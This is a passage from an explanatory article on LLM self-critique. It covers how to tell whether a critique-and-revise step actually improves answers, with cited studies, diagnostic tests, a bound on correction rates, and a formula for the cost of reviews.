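The last row is weaker evidence about revision. Xu and colleagues say the second model puts the answer into a consistent form, but it also reasons briefly about the question and produced many more changes in both directions, so it may have acted as another attempt. Without it, Qwen3.5-9B improved by 7.6 points, which is the better estimate of the rewards' effect. It is also unclear how well the method would handle criticism with real content, because the templates had none.

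### Signs of an idle critique step, and when to skip it

Frequent mentions of reflection and retries in a log are poor evidence that a critique step is working. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, had an agent list the datasets mentioned in 50 research papers. A fixed procedure without reflection produced 158 records. An agent that checked its output by simple rules and retried poor results produced 165, and one that also wrote reflections produced 168. The two agents' shared log contained almost 2,000 mentions of reflection and more than 2,200 of retries, yet 161 of their records were the same. Each version ran only once and there was no answer key, so the three extra records could be incorrect or due to chance.

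It is more useful to compare how often the critic approves right drafts with how often it approves wrong ones. If the two rates are about equal, its verdicts don't help tell right drafts from wrong ones, however detailed its comments are. GPT-4 came close to this on graph colouring, where it rejected nearly all solutions, right or wrong. A critic that approves almost everything has the same problem, which is easier to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong.

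Developers can also run the revision step with no critique, or with a critique of some other task. If the results stay the same, the model is not using what the critic writes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the large model fixed 86.3% of the artificial faults without feedback and 95.6% with it. Feedback therefore added only about 9 points, much less than the 95.6% rate alone would suggest. It added 35 points for the small model.

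Feeding the step some drafts that are known to be wrong also helps. The same model's earlier mistakes are better than invented ones, since Tsui's results suggest that models can handle planted errors far better than their own. Finding no repairs in a small sample doesn't show that the step never works. If it repairs none of *n* wrong drafts, its true correction rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 60 drafts, that means it might still fix one in 20.

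Skipping the critique step is reasonable when the critic can't distinguish correct drafts from incorrect ones, or when the accuracy formula predicts that revision would break more answers than it fixes. It is also reasonable when a reliable test already identifies failures, unless the critique explains them well enough to improve the next attempt. If the harness doesn't let the critic affect the main decision, a developer who wants that decision reviewed needs a different step.

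In other cases, the choice depends on what an error costs. If a share *a* of drafts is right, the step repairs a share *r* of the rest and it spoils none, one repaired answer takes on average

1 / ((1 − a)r)

reviews. With 95% of drafts right and a tenth of the others repaired, that is 200 reviews for each repair. This would be a poor use of computation for casual questions, but a cheap precaution for code that controls payments.
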